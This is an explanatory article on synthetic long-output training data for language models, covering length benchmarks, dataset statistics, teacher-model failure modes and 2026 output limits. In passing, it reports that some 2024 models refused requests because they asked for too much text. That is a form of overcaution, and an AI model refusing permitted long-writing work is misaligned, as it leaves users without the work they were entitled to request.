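# Synthetic long-output training data for language models: length, quality and the limits of the teacher model

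## Why language models stopped writing at about 2,000 words

Synthetic long-output training data are long texts, written wholly or partly by one language model, that developers use to teach another to write at length. Developers make them because chat models learn from pairs of a request and a response, and although people have written many books and reports, pairs with responses of several thousand words are rare.

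A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. An English word averages somewhat more than one token; Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Long-Context LLMs Research from Input to Output*, count 4,000 tokens as about 2,600 words. The model writes one token at a time, predicting each from all the text before it. It stops when it picks a special end-of-sequence token or reaches the provider's limit on output length.

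Developers train such a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which includes long documents. The resulting base model can continue text but does not reliably carry out requests. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the base model on instructions paired with responses, so that it learns to produce similar responses. Writing good responses by hand is slow, so developers often have a stronger model, the teacher, write them for the model being trained, the student. Each training response normally ends with an end-of-sequence marker, so the student learns both what a response contains and where it stops.

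A model that can read long texts won't necessarily write them. The context window is the number of tokens a model can work with at once, including both the user's input and what the model has already written. Developers had expanded it from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, and in some models to a million. At Wu and colleagues' ratio, 128,000 tokens is about 83,000 words, so a model with that window had room to write a novel in reply to a one-line request, but in 2024 it typically wrote a few pages.

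Researchers had mostly been looking at the reading side. Wu and colleagues went through the 2024 papers of six large machine-learning and language-processing conferences and found 104 on long contexts, of which two dealt with long output. Users did want long output. From 100,000 real requests, with the model Llama-3.3-70B estimating how long an answer each one needed, the same team concluded that demand for outputs of 4,000 to 8,000 words was nearly 15 times the demand for inputs of that length. (A model's guess at the length a user needs is a soft measurement, and for most other lengths the ratio was nearer two or three.)

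### The LongWrite-Ruler test

*LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a small test, LongWrite-Ruler, to measure the gap between how much models can read and how much they can write. The test has four writing tasks, each in English and Chinese: a novel about a teenage heroine, an article on the history of the Roman Empire, a paper on climate change and the world economy, and a travel guide to China. Each of these eight instructions was used with six requested lengths (1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 words), which makes 48 prompts. The researchers gave the prompts to four proprietary models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) and four with publicly available weights (GLM-4-9B-chat, two sizes of Llama 3.1, and Mistral Large), then averaged the length of the answers over the eight instructions.

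Output length levelled off near 2,000 words for all eight models. Average length fell for requests above 10,000 words because the models refused more often.

The providers' output limits do not explain the plateau. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were capped at 4,096 output tokens, or about 2,700 words. But GPT-4o mini was capped at 16,384 tokens, and the testers let the downloadable models run to 32,000. These models stopped at about the same length, and no answer in the test was cut off at its cap. Almost no answers contained repeated filler, so repetition did not inflate the lengths. The 2,000-word figure is approximate and mixes units, because Chinese text is counted in characters, and a Chinese character usually carries less meaning than an English word.

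Newer models no longer stop at about 2,000 words. In the tests in *Lost in Stories* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote more than 6,000 words in about nine stories out of ten, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has an output limit of 128,000 tokens. Training data still matters, however, because a model fine-tuned on ordinary chat responses, few of which exceed 2,000 words, will probably still write short responses.

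### Removing the long examples

Bai and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuning data caused the limit, on the principle that "one can only speak as long as one has read". They tested this with GLM-4-9B, a nine-billion-parameter base model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and 180,000 chat examples from the supervised fine-tuning data of the GLM-4 models. They filtered the examples into three training sets, with maximum response lengths of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words. They trained the same base model on each set and ran LongWrite-Ruler on the resulting models, this time asking for 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 words.

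| Longest response allowed in training (words) | Share of data kept | Examples left, roughly | Longest output of the trained model (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 72% | 129,600 | about 600 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 176,400 | about 900 |
| 2,000 | 99.9% | 179,800 | about 1,800 |

The average answer also grew at each requested length, so the effect does not rest on a few freak outputs.

The first row is the weak point because the 500-word limit removes 28% of the training data, about 50,000 examples, and these are not a random sample. Long responses tend to answer different requests from short ones, so this model was trained on less data overall and probably on very few essays and guides of the kind LongWrite-Ruler tests. A control would remove 28% of the examples at random, whatever their length, but Bai and colleagues report no such run.

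The other two rows are better evidence. The 1,000-word and 2,000-word sets differ by about 3,400 examples, under 2% of the data, which is too little to plausibly explain why the longest output doubled. But the extra examples were presumably different kinds of task as well as longer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of task type. There are also only three data points, all from one base model, and output length is noisy. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang et al., 2026) reports that many models varied widely in output length when given the same prompts five times.

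### Scoring length: LongBench-Write

LongWrite-Ruler measures only the length of answers, so Bai and colleagues built LongBench-Write to measure more. It has 120 writing requests, 60 in Chinese and 60 in English, which they took from user logs and rewrote by hand to remove private details. The requests include fiction, news reports and teaching material, and each states a length. Of these, 26 ask for under 500 words, 36 for 500 to 2,000, 31 for 2,000 to 4,000, and 27 for 4,000 to 20,000.

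Each answer gets two scores out of 100. The quality score comes from a model judge, that is, a language model that grades another model's output. Here the judge is GPT-4o, which rates the answer for relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, breadth and depth, and reading experience, under an instruction to ignore length (how far to trust such judges is a question for later). The length score comes from a formula. If the request is for $l$ words and the model writes $l'$, the score is

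$$S_l = \begin{cases} 100 \cdot \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{l'/l - 1}{3}\right) & \text{if } l' > l \\ 100 \cdot \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{l/l' - 1}{2}\right) & \text{if } l' \le l \end{cases}$$

If a prompt asks for 10,000 words, a 5,000-word answer gives $l/l' = 2$. Subtracting 1 and halving the result gives a penalty of 0.5, so the score is 50. A 2,000-word answer gives $l/l' = 5$, which makes the bracket −1 and the score 0. Any answer of a third of the requested length or less scores 0, so a 2,000-word answer scores the same as a one-line refusal. The penalty for overshooting is smaller. A 20,000-word answer would still score 67, and the score reaches 0 only at 40,000 words. For short answers, the penalty is linear in the ratio $l/l'$ rather than in the word count, so each missing word lowers the score more as the answer gets shorter. Dropping from 10,000 words to 5,000 loses 50 points, and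 dropping from 5,000 to about 3,300 loses the other 50.

The overall score is the average of the length and quality scores, which favors models that write short responses. GPT-4o scored 78.6 overall but 5.6 for length on the 27 longest requests. *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, also gives word counts. The eight 2024 models performed as follows on those 27 requests, which asked for an average of 8,000 words and a median of 6,000.

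| Model | Mean length (words) | Median length (words) | Length score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,399 | 2,881 | 26.0 | 80.9 |
| Mistral Large | 1,685 | 1,652 | 9.3 | 82.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,631 | 1,519 | 5.9 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1,549 | 1,399 | 5.6 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 1,427 | 1,194 | 3.8 | 74.7 |
| GLM-4-9B-chat | 1,156 | 1,070 | 0.2 | 78.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 959 | 991 | 0 | 57.1 |
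| GPT-4 Turbo | 907 | 701 | 0 | 78.7 |

The 2,000-word figure was an overestimate for seven of the eight models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote well over 2,000 words, and its median answer was near its 4,096-token cap, so the cap may have limited the length of that one model's answers.

### Does the longest example set the ceiling?

Bai and colleagues conclude that a model's maximum output length is "effectively capped by the upper limit of output lengths" in its SFT data, but their results support only a weaker claim.

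About 0.1% of the 180,000 chat examples, or roughly 180, ran past 2,000 words. When Bai and colleagues trained GLM-4-9B on this general data alone, the model scored 0 for length on the longest requests, meaning that every answer was less than a third of the requested length. A model that could reliably write even 2,000 words would have scored above 0 on any request for fewer than 6,000. The few long examples were not enough to teach GLM-4-9B to do that.

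Bai and colleagues then added 6,000 long examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words, made by having GPT-4o plan each text and write it piece by piece. These were about 3% of the enlarged training set. The length score on the longest requests rose from 0 to 80.3, and the mean answer there reached 7,528 words. This is much better evidence for the data explanation than the filtering experiment, because the base model and the 180,000 general examples stayed the same and only the long examples were added. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides independent support. On requests for 8,192 words, both of the models that Bai and colleagues had trained this way with SFT beat the corresponding ordinary models, by 22 and 32 points on the benchmark's own length measure.

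After training, the models' longest outputs on LongWrite-Ruler were between 10,000 and 20,000 words, although the training data included examples of up to 32,000 words. Bai and colleagues attribute this limit to the scarcity of very long examples, since fewer than 100 had 20,000 words or more. If they are right, the maximum output length depends on how many training examples are near that length, and the single longest example hardly matters.

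A model can still write short after fine-tuning on thousands of long responses. Bai and colleagues replaced their 6,000 examples with 6,000 documents of 2,000 to 32,000 words from pretraining data, and had a model write an instruction to fit each one. The student again scored 0 for length on the longest requests. On requests for 2,000 to 4,000 words it scored 18.1, below the 25.7 of the model trained without added long examples. They attribute this to messy web text and instructions unlike those of real users.

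Zhang and colleagues place the cause earlier, mostly in pretraining. They gave four base models worked examples in the prompt, so that the models would answer in the right form, and asked for 8,192 words. The models' average answer lengths ranged from 567 words (GLM-4-9B) to 1,090 (Llama-3.1-8B), and all four sometimes refused, though no one had fine-tuned them to refuse. Zhang and colleagues guess that pretraining text contains too little long-form writing.

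This deserves some weight, particularly as one of the four is the base model from the filtering experiment. But a base model continues the pattern in its prompt, so short worked examples there could have shortened the answers. And GLM-4-9B, which averaged 567 words here, averaged 7,528 on requests of similar length after training on the 6,000 long examples. Pretraining may well explain the model's initial output length, but it did not prevent SFT from greatly increasing it.

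A model can also learn to write past the length limit without long SFT examples, provided that something in training rewards length. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to *LongWriter* by some of the same authors, used no long fine-tuning examples. It trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning, which means scoring the model's own outputs and pushing it towards the ones that score well. One of the scores rewarded answers of the right length, and it rose steadily during training. The best version had first been trained on a further 30 billion tokens of books, reports and papers, but the versions without that extra training improved as well.

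It is less clear why, inside the model, generation stops early. One long-suspected cause is the end-of-sequence marker. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) trained networks with and without the marker on small artificial tasks, and supplied the correct stopping point themselves. The networks trained without it did far better on sequences longer than those in their training data, up to ten times longer in one task. That fits the idea that a model learns roughly where to stop from the lengths it has seen.

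However, blocking the end-of-text marker does not make a finished chat model write a coherent longer text. When Bai and colleagues set the marker's probability to zero in GLM-4-9B-chat until the answer reached the requested length, the model kept repeating its answer or produced strings of the same word, sometimes the same emoji, evidently because it had not learned how to continue.

Zhang and colleagues measured the marker's probability directly. In some models, for requests up to 2,048 words, asking for more words made the marker less likely. At very long requests this relation broke down and often reversed. In another study, He and colleagues trace unstable lengths to patterns in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. By adjusting token probabilities during writing, without any training, they raised their test model's average output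 by 148%. Changing how a model runs can therefore lift some of the ceiling. The 6,000 added examples had a larger effect, raising the length of answers to the longest requests from 1,156 words in GLM-4-9B-chat to 7,528, an increase of about 550%, though the two gains are not strictly comparable because the models and tests differ.

Many SFT datasets consist of responses from strong models, and in 2024 those models also stopped at around 2,000 words. A student trained on their responses learns to stop there too. Training the student on its own outputs does not help, because they are no longer than the teacher's. Bai and colleagues therefore ruled out ordinary model-written data as a solution and had GPT-4o write their long examples in pieces.

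## Input and output lengths in existing datasets

LongWriter-6k is a dataset of 6,000 long examples that Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o write in pieces. Wu and colleagues compared its average input and output lengths with those of three other supervised fine-tuning datasets. The last column is the average output length divided by the average input length.

| Dataset | Average input (words) | Average output (words) | Output ÷ input |
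|---|---|---|---|
| LongAlpaca-12k | 5,945 | 218 | 0.04 |
| LongAlign-10k | 12,134 | 169 | 0.01 |
| Suri | 347 | 4,371 | 13 |
| LongWriter-6k | 262 | 5,333 | 20 |

Wu and colleagues label all four "long-context" datasets, but the label covers two opposite kinds of data. LongAlpaca-12k and LongAlign-10k consist mostly of long-input examples. The instruction includes a document, such as a book or an academic paper, and the response deals with a question about it in a paragraph or two. Suri and LongWriter-6k consist of long-output examples, with instructions that fit on a page and responses of several thousand words. (Suri's responses are human texts, and a model wrote the instructions to fit them.)

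Long-input and long-output datasets train different skills because supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model only on the response. Bai, Lv and colleagues (2024), who introduced LongAlign-10k in *LongAlign*, compute the training error only on the response tokens. The response makes up about 1% of the words in an average LongAlign-10k example, compared with about 95% in LongWriter-6k. The model reads the remaining words but isn't trained to produce them.

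Findings about "long-context" fine-tuning may not apply to long writing. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Long Helps Short*, report that fine-tuning on long-context data improves a model's results on short tasks. Over nine benchmarks, the three models they trained on long-context data averaged 57.8 to 58.3, while the two they trained on ordinary short data averaged 53.4 and 57.5. But all three long-context datasets, including LongAlpaca, have long inputs rather than long outputs, so the experiment doesn't show what long-output data would do.

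Suri and LongWriter-6k are also extreme compared with older fine-tuning data. *Suri* (Pham, Sun and Iyyer, 2024) lists average response lengths of 44 words for Alpaca, a set of general instructions, 298 for LongForm-C, and 735 for WritingPrompts, a creative-writing set. These figures are almost certainly in words, because the paper elsewhere puts the average Suri instruction at about 411 tokens, which is roughly the length of a 347-word instruction. Some doubt remains because the text beside the table describes Suri's responses as longer than 4,000 tokens.

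### Token counts for long-input datasets

In *LongForge*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured the lengths of seven long-input datasets in tokens. They drew 2,048 examples from each dataset, repeated this three times and averaged the results. The counts given here use the Qwen models' tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

| Dataset | Average input (tokens) | Average output (tokens) | Output ÷ input |
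|---|---|---|---|
| LongFaith | 2,643 | 228 | 0.09 |
| LongMagpie | 5,496 | 754 | 0.14 |
| LongAlpaca | 12,559 | 270 | 0.02 |
| LongAlign | 16,072 | 182 | 0.01 |
| SEALONG | 19,157 | 264 | 0.01 |
| LongReward | 21,858 | 278 | 0.01 |
| LongMIT | 69,554 | 145 | 0.002 |

Inputs vary by a factor of 26 and outputs by a factor of five, and the dataset with the longest inputs has the shortest outputs. The way developers make such data largely explains the short outputs. According to the appendix to *LongAlign* (2024), Claude 2.1 wrote five questions about each long document in that dataset, and the researchers picked one at random and had Claude answer it. The answer to a single question about a book is seldom longer than a few paragraphs.

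Two datasets appear in both tables, and their figures do not match. For LongAlign the units account for the gap. An input of 12,134 words against 16,072 tokens gives about 1.3 tokens per word, which is normal for English. (About 10% of LongAlign is Chinese, where the idea of a word count is shakier.)

For LongAlpaca the same calculation gives 2.1 tokens per word, which is too many, probably because the two averages cover different examples. Bai, Lv and colleagues note that LongAlpaca's 12,000 examples consist of 9,000 long question-answer pairs and 3,000 short ones. *Flora* (2025) puts the average for the whole set at 9,400 tokens. If the short pairs add almost nothing to the total, the long ones must average about 12,500 tokens, which is very close to Chen and colleagues' figure. Chen and colleagues converted every example to a document, a question and an answer, and the short pairs presumably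 have no document. They don't mention dropping these pairs, but the figures are hard to explain unless they did. Wu and colleagues' average appears to cover all 12,000 examples.

That still leaves about 1.6 tokens per word over the whole set, which is a little high, but much of LongAlpaca comes from academic papers, where formulas and reference lists split into many tokens.

Token counts also depend on the tokenizer. LongMIT's average input rises 12%, from 69,554 tokens to 77,957, with the Llama tokenizer. Bai, Lv and colleagues give 64,000 tokens as the upper end of LongAlign's range, using a tokenizer that encodes Chinese text in fewer tokens, while *Flora* lists a maximum of 86,000 for the same dataset. A difference of about 10% between two published token counts is therefore unimportant.

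### What the averages hide

LongAlpaca's inputs average 5,945 words, but few are close to that length because the dataset mixes long and short pairs. If the short inputs are negligible in length, the long ones average around 7,900 words.

Suri and LongWriter-6k have similar average response lengths, at 4,371 and 5,333 words, but they differ at the upper end of the distribution, which matters most for long writing. LongWriter-6k's responses are spread fairly evenly between 2,000 and 10,000 words, and a few are much longer. Pham and colleagues limited Suri's texts to between 2,048 and 5,024 words. Given that maximum and the average of 4,371, more than half of Suri's responses must be longer than 3,500 words. Suri therefore has many responses of about 4,000 words but none of 10,000, although it has 20,000 examples to LongWriter-6k's 6,000.

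Fewer than 100 responses in LongWriter-6k, under 2% of the set, have 20,000 words or more, and this scarcity may limit how long the trained models write. These responses have little effect on the mean length, since 100 responses of 20,000 words would contribute only about 330 of its 5,333 words. For someone choosing a dataset, the number of responses near the target length is more useful than the average.

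The unit of length is also mixed, as it was in LongWrite-Ruler. Roughly half of LongWriter-6k is in Chinese, so if Wu and colleagues counted each Chinese character as a word, the average of 5,333 overstates how much the texts contain.

### Training data from 2025 and 2026

Newer datasets are harder to place in the first table because their makers publish different measures of length.

| Source | Contents | Published length |
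|---|---|---|
| *LARFT* (2026) | 8,732 training examples, each with a stated length | requests for 10 to 4,000 words |
| *$\pi^2$* (2026) | reasoning over long inputs | reasoning traces with a median of 1,480 tokens |
| Chen and colleagues' LongForge-N | dialogues of about five questions on one document | average of 19,805 tokens in, 3,385 out |
| *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) | about 100,000 records, mostly of long tasks | average of 45,000 tokens for the whole record |

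*LARFT* is the closest to LongWriter-6k in purpose, since it trains models to write to a requested length, but its requests stop at 4,000 words. Its tests also stop there because of limits on how much its base models can write.

Outputs in long-input datasets are getting longer. The traces in *$\pi^2$* include the model's reasoning, and half of them are longer than 1,480 tokens, about eight times LongAlign's average output. LongForge-N reaches 3,385 output tokens by combining several answers of roughly 700 tokens each, so it still doesn't train a model to write one long text.

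The average record in *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* is more than five times as long as LongWriter-6k's average response, which is about 8,200 tokens at Wu and colleagues' ratio of words to tokens. But a record includes the instruction as well as everything that follows, and much of it is code and step-by-step reasoning. The instruction-following part of the dataset, where one would expect to find essays and reports, averages only 3,000 tokens per record. A model can now be trained on many long sequences that include very little long prose.

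Long-input data remain in use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a fine-tuning mix in which question answering over inputs of 16,000 to 200,000 tokens makes up 3.78% of the examples and 8.56% of the tokens. Because the two shares can differ by more than a factor of two, readers cannot infer one from the other when a developer reports only one.

### How much of the document the answers use

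The answer to a long input may depend on only a small part of it. Chen and colleagues checked for this in the same seven long-input datasets. They sampled 1,000 examples from each and dropped the 2.4% for which their program could not build a usable result, leaving 6,834 examples.

The program splits the document into chunks of at most 1,200 characters and the answer into sentences. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then searches every chunk for passages that support a sentence of the answer, and links passages and sentences into a graph of reasoning steps. It also breaks the question into the separate pieces of information that the question asks for, without seeing the answer. Ordinary code then computes four measures from the graph:

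- **Breadth** is the number of distinct passages that the answer uses.
- **Depth** is the number of steps in the longest chain from a passage to a sentence that directly answers the question. Steps that only reword their source do not count.
- **Correctness** is the share of reasoning steps that follow from what they rest on.
- **Completeness** is the share of the requested pieces of information that some sentence with a link to the document supplies.

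Suppose the question is whether a company's sales grew faster than its costs. The answer uses sales figures for two years from two passages and cost figures from two others, calculates both growth rates, and compares them. Its breadth is 4 and its depth is 2. If the cost growth rate is wrong, one of the three steps fails and correctness is 2/3. Completeness is still 1, because it measures whether the answer addresses what the question asks, even if the answer is wrong.

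The median answer used five passages. On average, only 12.1% of a document's chunks supplied any evidence, and in LongMIT, which has the longest documents, the figure was 2.5%. To see how evidence grows with length, Chen and colleagues fitted the relation

$$E \propto M^{\beta}$$

where $M$ is the number of chunks in the document and $E$ is the number that supply evidence. If answers always drew on the same share of the document, $\beta$ would be 1. The fit over all seven datasets gave 0.15. A document ten times as long therefore supplies about $10^{0.15} \approx 1.4$ times as much evidence, an increase of about 40%, and the share of it in use falls to roughly a seventh. The highest value for a single dataset was 0.34, for LongReward, and LongMIT's was almost exactly zero.

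The way developers write questions partly explains why examples use so little of a long input. *Instella* (2025) describes long-input data in which a model sees only a random stretch of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens from a document and writes a question and answer from it. The training example includes the whole document, which can be up to 128,000 tokens long, and at that length the relevant stretch is at most about 6% of the input. Asking only one question per document also keeps the share low. When Chen and colleagues put about five questions on different parts of a document into one example, the share in use rose to 51.9%.

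Many real questions about a long contract can be answered from one clause, so low use of the input is not always a fault. It matters if the aim is to teach a model to combine material from across a document. Chen and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they chose a mix with greater breadth and depth from the same pool of generated questions, a model trained on the result made a small but real gain, averaging 1.16 points over six long-input benchmarks.

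Answers were also shallow. The depth was 1 in 43.4% of examples, meaning the answer contained no intermediate reasoning, and at most 2 in 82.2%.

The most worrying results are for correctness. Of all the reasoning steps, 23.3% did not follow from the passages or earlier sentences they relied on, and only 43.8% of examples had every step supported. Average correctness varied widely between datasets, from 0.905 for LongAlign to 0.572 for LongAlpaca, where more than half of the steps were unsupported in 39% of examples. Longer chains of reasoning were somewhat more likely to contain an unsupported step. Such a step can still be true, because a model may add a correct fact from its own knowledge, but training on these answers gives a student model practice in asserting things the document does not support.

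Completeness averaged 0.913, but this is less impressive than it looks because in 82.4% of examples the question had only one part, so the score could only be 0 or 1.

These numbers all come from a model's judgments, so Chen and colleagues had two PhD students experienced in labelling long texts check 346 examples independently. For each measure, the students worked out their own value and rated the program's as consistent, slightly off or badly off. By the stricter student's ratings, the program's value was consistent or only slightly off in 99.7% of cases for breadth, 97.4% for depth, 98.0% for completeness and 89.6% for correctness.

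The finding on breadth looks safe, except that the students worked from the graph the model had built, so they would have been less likely to notice a passage the model had missed altogether. The figure of 23.3% for unsupported steps is less certain. The students agreed on the three-way rating for correctness in only 67% of cases, and the program counts any judgment it cannot read as "unsupported", which raises the figure slightly. A fair estimate is roughly a fifth to a quarter.

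The audit cannot be applied to long-output data because it checks each answer against a source document, and a novel or an essay written from a one-line request has none.

### Whether the instructions resemble real requests

For long-output data, a more useful check is whether the instructions resemble what people ask for. Wu and colleagues compared the instructions in LongWriter-6k and Suri with requests in WildChat, a public log of a million conversations between users and ChatGPT. They used Llama-3.3-70B to pick out the WildChat requests that seemed to need responses of more than 2,000 words. They then converted all three sets into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts, and plotted them in two dimensions. LongWriter-6k's instructions overlapped with part of the real requests, while Suri's barely overlapped with them.

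Wu and colleagues' plot is weak evidence about LongWriter-6k. Bai and colleagues took 3,000 of the dataset's 6,000 instructions from WildChat, so some overlap was guaranteed. The other 3,000 came from the fine-tuning data of the GLM-4 models and are mostly in Chinese, so some of the mismatch may come from language and not from what people want written. Wu and colleagues give no number for the overlap, and reducing high-dimensional data to a two-dimensional plot distorts distances.

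The result for Suri is easier to believe because few users write instructions in Suri's format. Each instruction has a main goal and about ten constraints on content and style, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote after reading the finished text. Still, this kind of plot can't distinguish an unusual format from an unusual topic.

Estimates of real demand for long output depend on how it is counted. Bai and colleagues found that just over 1% of WildChat prompts explicitly ask for more than 2,000 words. Wu and colleagues estimated that demand in WildChat for outputs of 4,000 to 8,000 words was almost 20 times that for inputs of the same length. They note that WildChat had no file upload, so the log undercounts long inputs and the ratio is too high.

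None of the studies compared here tested whether closer instructions produce a better model. Bai and colleagues' failed attempt with 6,000 pretraining documents doesn't answer this question, because it combined unrealistic instructions with messy text.

The closest direct test comes from long-input data. *WildLong* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to extract features such as the task, the user's purpose and the output format from 32,000 long WildChat conversations. It recombined the features into new instructions and paired the instructions with documents of 2,000 to 30,000 tokens, producing 150,000 examples. After training on this data, Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.1 on RULER, a test of long-input skills, compared with 81.2 to 81.9 after training on LongAlpaca, LongAlign or LongReward.

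That comparison favors *WildLong* on quantity as well as realism, since LongAlpaca and LongAlign have only about 10,000 examples each. In a fairer test with 20,000 examples per set, Li and colleagues compared their recombined instructions with instructions taken directly from WildChat and attached to long documents. Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.6 with the recombined instructions and 82.2 with the direct ones, while Mistral-7B scored 78.0 and 74.2. Both sets of instructions derive from real requests, so realism does not explain the gap for Mistral-7B. Li and colleagues suspect that the recombined instructions are more varied and more difficult.

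## Asking a stronger model for the whole text at once

The simplest way to build a long-output dataset is to collect instructions, send each one to a teacher model in a single call, and keep the response as a training example.

Instructions that need long answers are rare in ordinary chat logs, so the developer has to search for them. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out requests that needed more than 2,000 words, then used simple rules to remove toxic requests and attempts to scrape data. They checked the selection by hand and judged that over 95% of the requests needed several thousand words. They then had GPT-4o write the answers in pieces, but the same search works when the model writes each answer in a single call.

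The calls themselves are cheap. Anthropic's *Batch processing* guide lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $10 per million output tokens, half the standard price, when requests are submitted in batches. A dataset the size of LongWriter-6k, with 6,000 responses of about 8,200 tokens each, would cost roughly $490 for about 49 million output tokens, plus the cost of any reasoning the model does before it answers. One batch can hold 100,000 requests.

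### What goes wrong in a single call

2024 models most often failed by stopping early. GPT-4o's length score on the 27 longest LongBench-Write requests was 5.6, which means that at most three of its answers reached half the requested length. A developer who kept only answers of at least that length would have discarded nearly all of them.

Early stopping is easy to miss because the provider's software reports it as a normal finish. The software returns a code with each response that shows whether the model stopped on its own or reached its token limit. In *Gemini 3 output limited to ~4k tokens instead of 65k*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer describes repeatedly asking Gemini 3 Flash for very long documents. The listed limit was 65,536 output tokens, but the model stopped at around 3,000 and the software returned the code for a normal finish, so anyone checking only that code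 would have kept all of those responses. This was one person's informal test of a preview model from December 2025.

Some 2024 models refused requests for being too long, while other refusals concern content. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, the model runs with safety classifiers that can decline a request, and developers can retry a declined request on another Claude model. Automatic switching to another model does not work in batches, so developers who submit requests in bulk have to find the refused ones and resubmit them. Leaving refusals of long requests in the data would teach the student to refuse long requests too. Dropping refused requests removes some topics from the dataset, and sending them to a second model mixes two teachers' styles.

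Truncation happens when a response reaches the token limit before it is finished. Many models reason before answering, and the reasoning counts toward the same limit, so truncation can happen sooner than expected. In *Production pipeline broken after Gemini 3 Flash Preview stopped working*, Rinkesh asked on Google's forum why Gemini 2.5 Flash had cut an answer off at about 5,862 tokens when its documented limit was far higher. The reply was that the model's internal reasoning counts against the limit, and that the full 65,000 tokens may not be available unless the developer explicitly requests them.

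*LongWeave* (2025), a benchmark of long-form writing, reports a worse failure in small reasoning models, some of which never finished reasoning and kept copying large chunks of the input until they hit the limit.

Truncated texts can harm training. If the developer's software automatically adds an end-of-sequence marker to every response, the student model learns to stop mid-sentence. Without the marker, the student trains on a long text but doesn't learn from it how to end one. Truncated texts are easy to filter out because the finish code identifies them.

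Padding is harder to detect because a word count does not reveal it. A teacher asked for 10,000 words when it has only 3,000 words' worth of material may restate its points, add summaries or stretch out its descriptions. The 2024 models rarely padded, but they stopped before they ran out of material. The risk should grow as teachers come closer to the requested length. Choosing requests that need several thousand words, as Bai and colleagues did, probably helps more than any filter applied afterwards.

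A response can also reach the right length and still omit part of what the user wanted. Of the errors tallied in *LongWeave*, 30.4% were failures to follow all the instructions and 12.4% were poor control of length. Filtering only on length would therefore miss the more frequent of the two problems.

### Why the student copies the teacher's ceiling

In supervised fine-tuning, the student learns to assign each next token the probability it has in the training data. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, write the quantity to minimize as

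$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(P_{\text{data}}(y_i)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(y_i)\right)\right]$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the response, and each probability depends on the instruction and the tokens before $y_i$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when the two are identical.

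The end-of-sequence marker is a token, so the student learns the teacher's probability of stopping along with its other token probabilities. As a simplified example, suppose a teacher has a 1 in 2,000 chance of stopping after each token. Its responses will average 2,000 tokens. A student that matches the teacher perfectly will have the same average, so better training only brings the student closer to that length.

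Sending the same prompts to the same teacher again adds variety to the dataset but doesn't change the typical length of the responses, because the new ones come from the same distribution.

Keeping only the longest of several responses increases length a little. If lengths follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the longest of five responses averages about $\mu + 1.16\sigma$, and the longest of 100 about $\mu + 2.5\sigma$. GPT-4o averaged 1,549 words on the longest LongBench-Write requests, whose requested lengths averaged 8,000 words. Assuming a standard deviation of 500 words, the longest of five responses would average about 2,130 words and the longest of 100 about 2,800. Generating 100 responses costs a hundred times as much as generating one, for less than double the length, and the longest responses may be the most padded.

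Fine-tuning a model repeatedly on its own outputs also doesn't raise its maximum output length, unless something in the loop favors longer responses. If the developer keeps the longest responses in each round and trains on them, the average length should gradually increase, as it does more quickly in reinforcement learning with a length reward. It is quicker to change the prompts, for example by asking for one section at a time, or to find a teacher that already writes longer responses.

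### Output ceilings in late 2026

Providers now permit far longer responses than they did in 2024. The table converts the new limits to words using the ratio in Google's *Understand and count tokens*, 100 tokens to about 60 to 80 English words. This ratio is for Gemini models, and other tokenizers will differ somewhat.

| Model | Most output allowed in one call (tokens) | Rough equivalent (English words) |
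|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 text models | about 64,000 | 38,000–51,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 128,000 | 77,000–102,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 128,000 | 77,000–102,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, batch requests only | 300,000 | 180,000–240,000 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,048,576 | 630,000–840,000 |

Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* lists the Gemini 3 limit, OpenAI lists the limit for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists the limit for that model. Anthropic offers the 300,000-token limit as a test feature for its Opus and Sonnet models and Haiku 5.5, but not for Fable. It suggests using the feature for book-length drafts and warns that one such response can take over an hour.

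Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released to all developers on October 13, 2026, has an output limit of a million tokens. However, the input, reasoning and output share a single window of that size, according to 杨 (2026), *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews. A long source document or long reasoning therefore leaves less room for the answer. The output limit of a sister model, Gemini 4 Neon, is unclear. According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* listing, Google's own page gives both 64,000 and a million tokens without explaining the difference.

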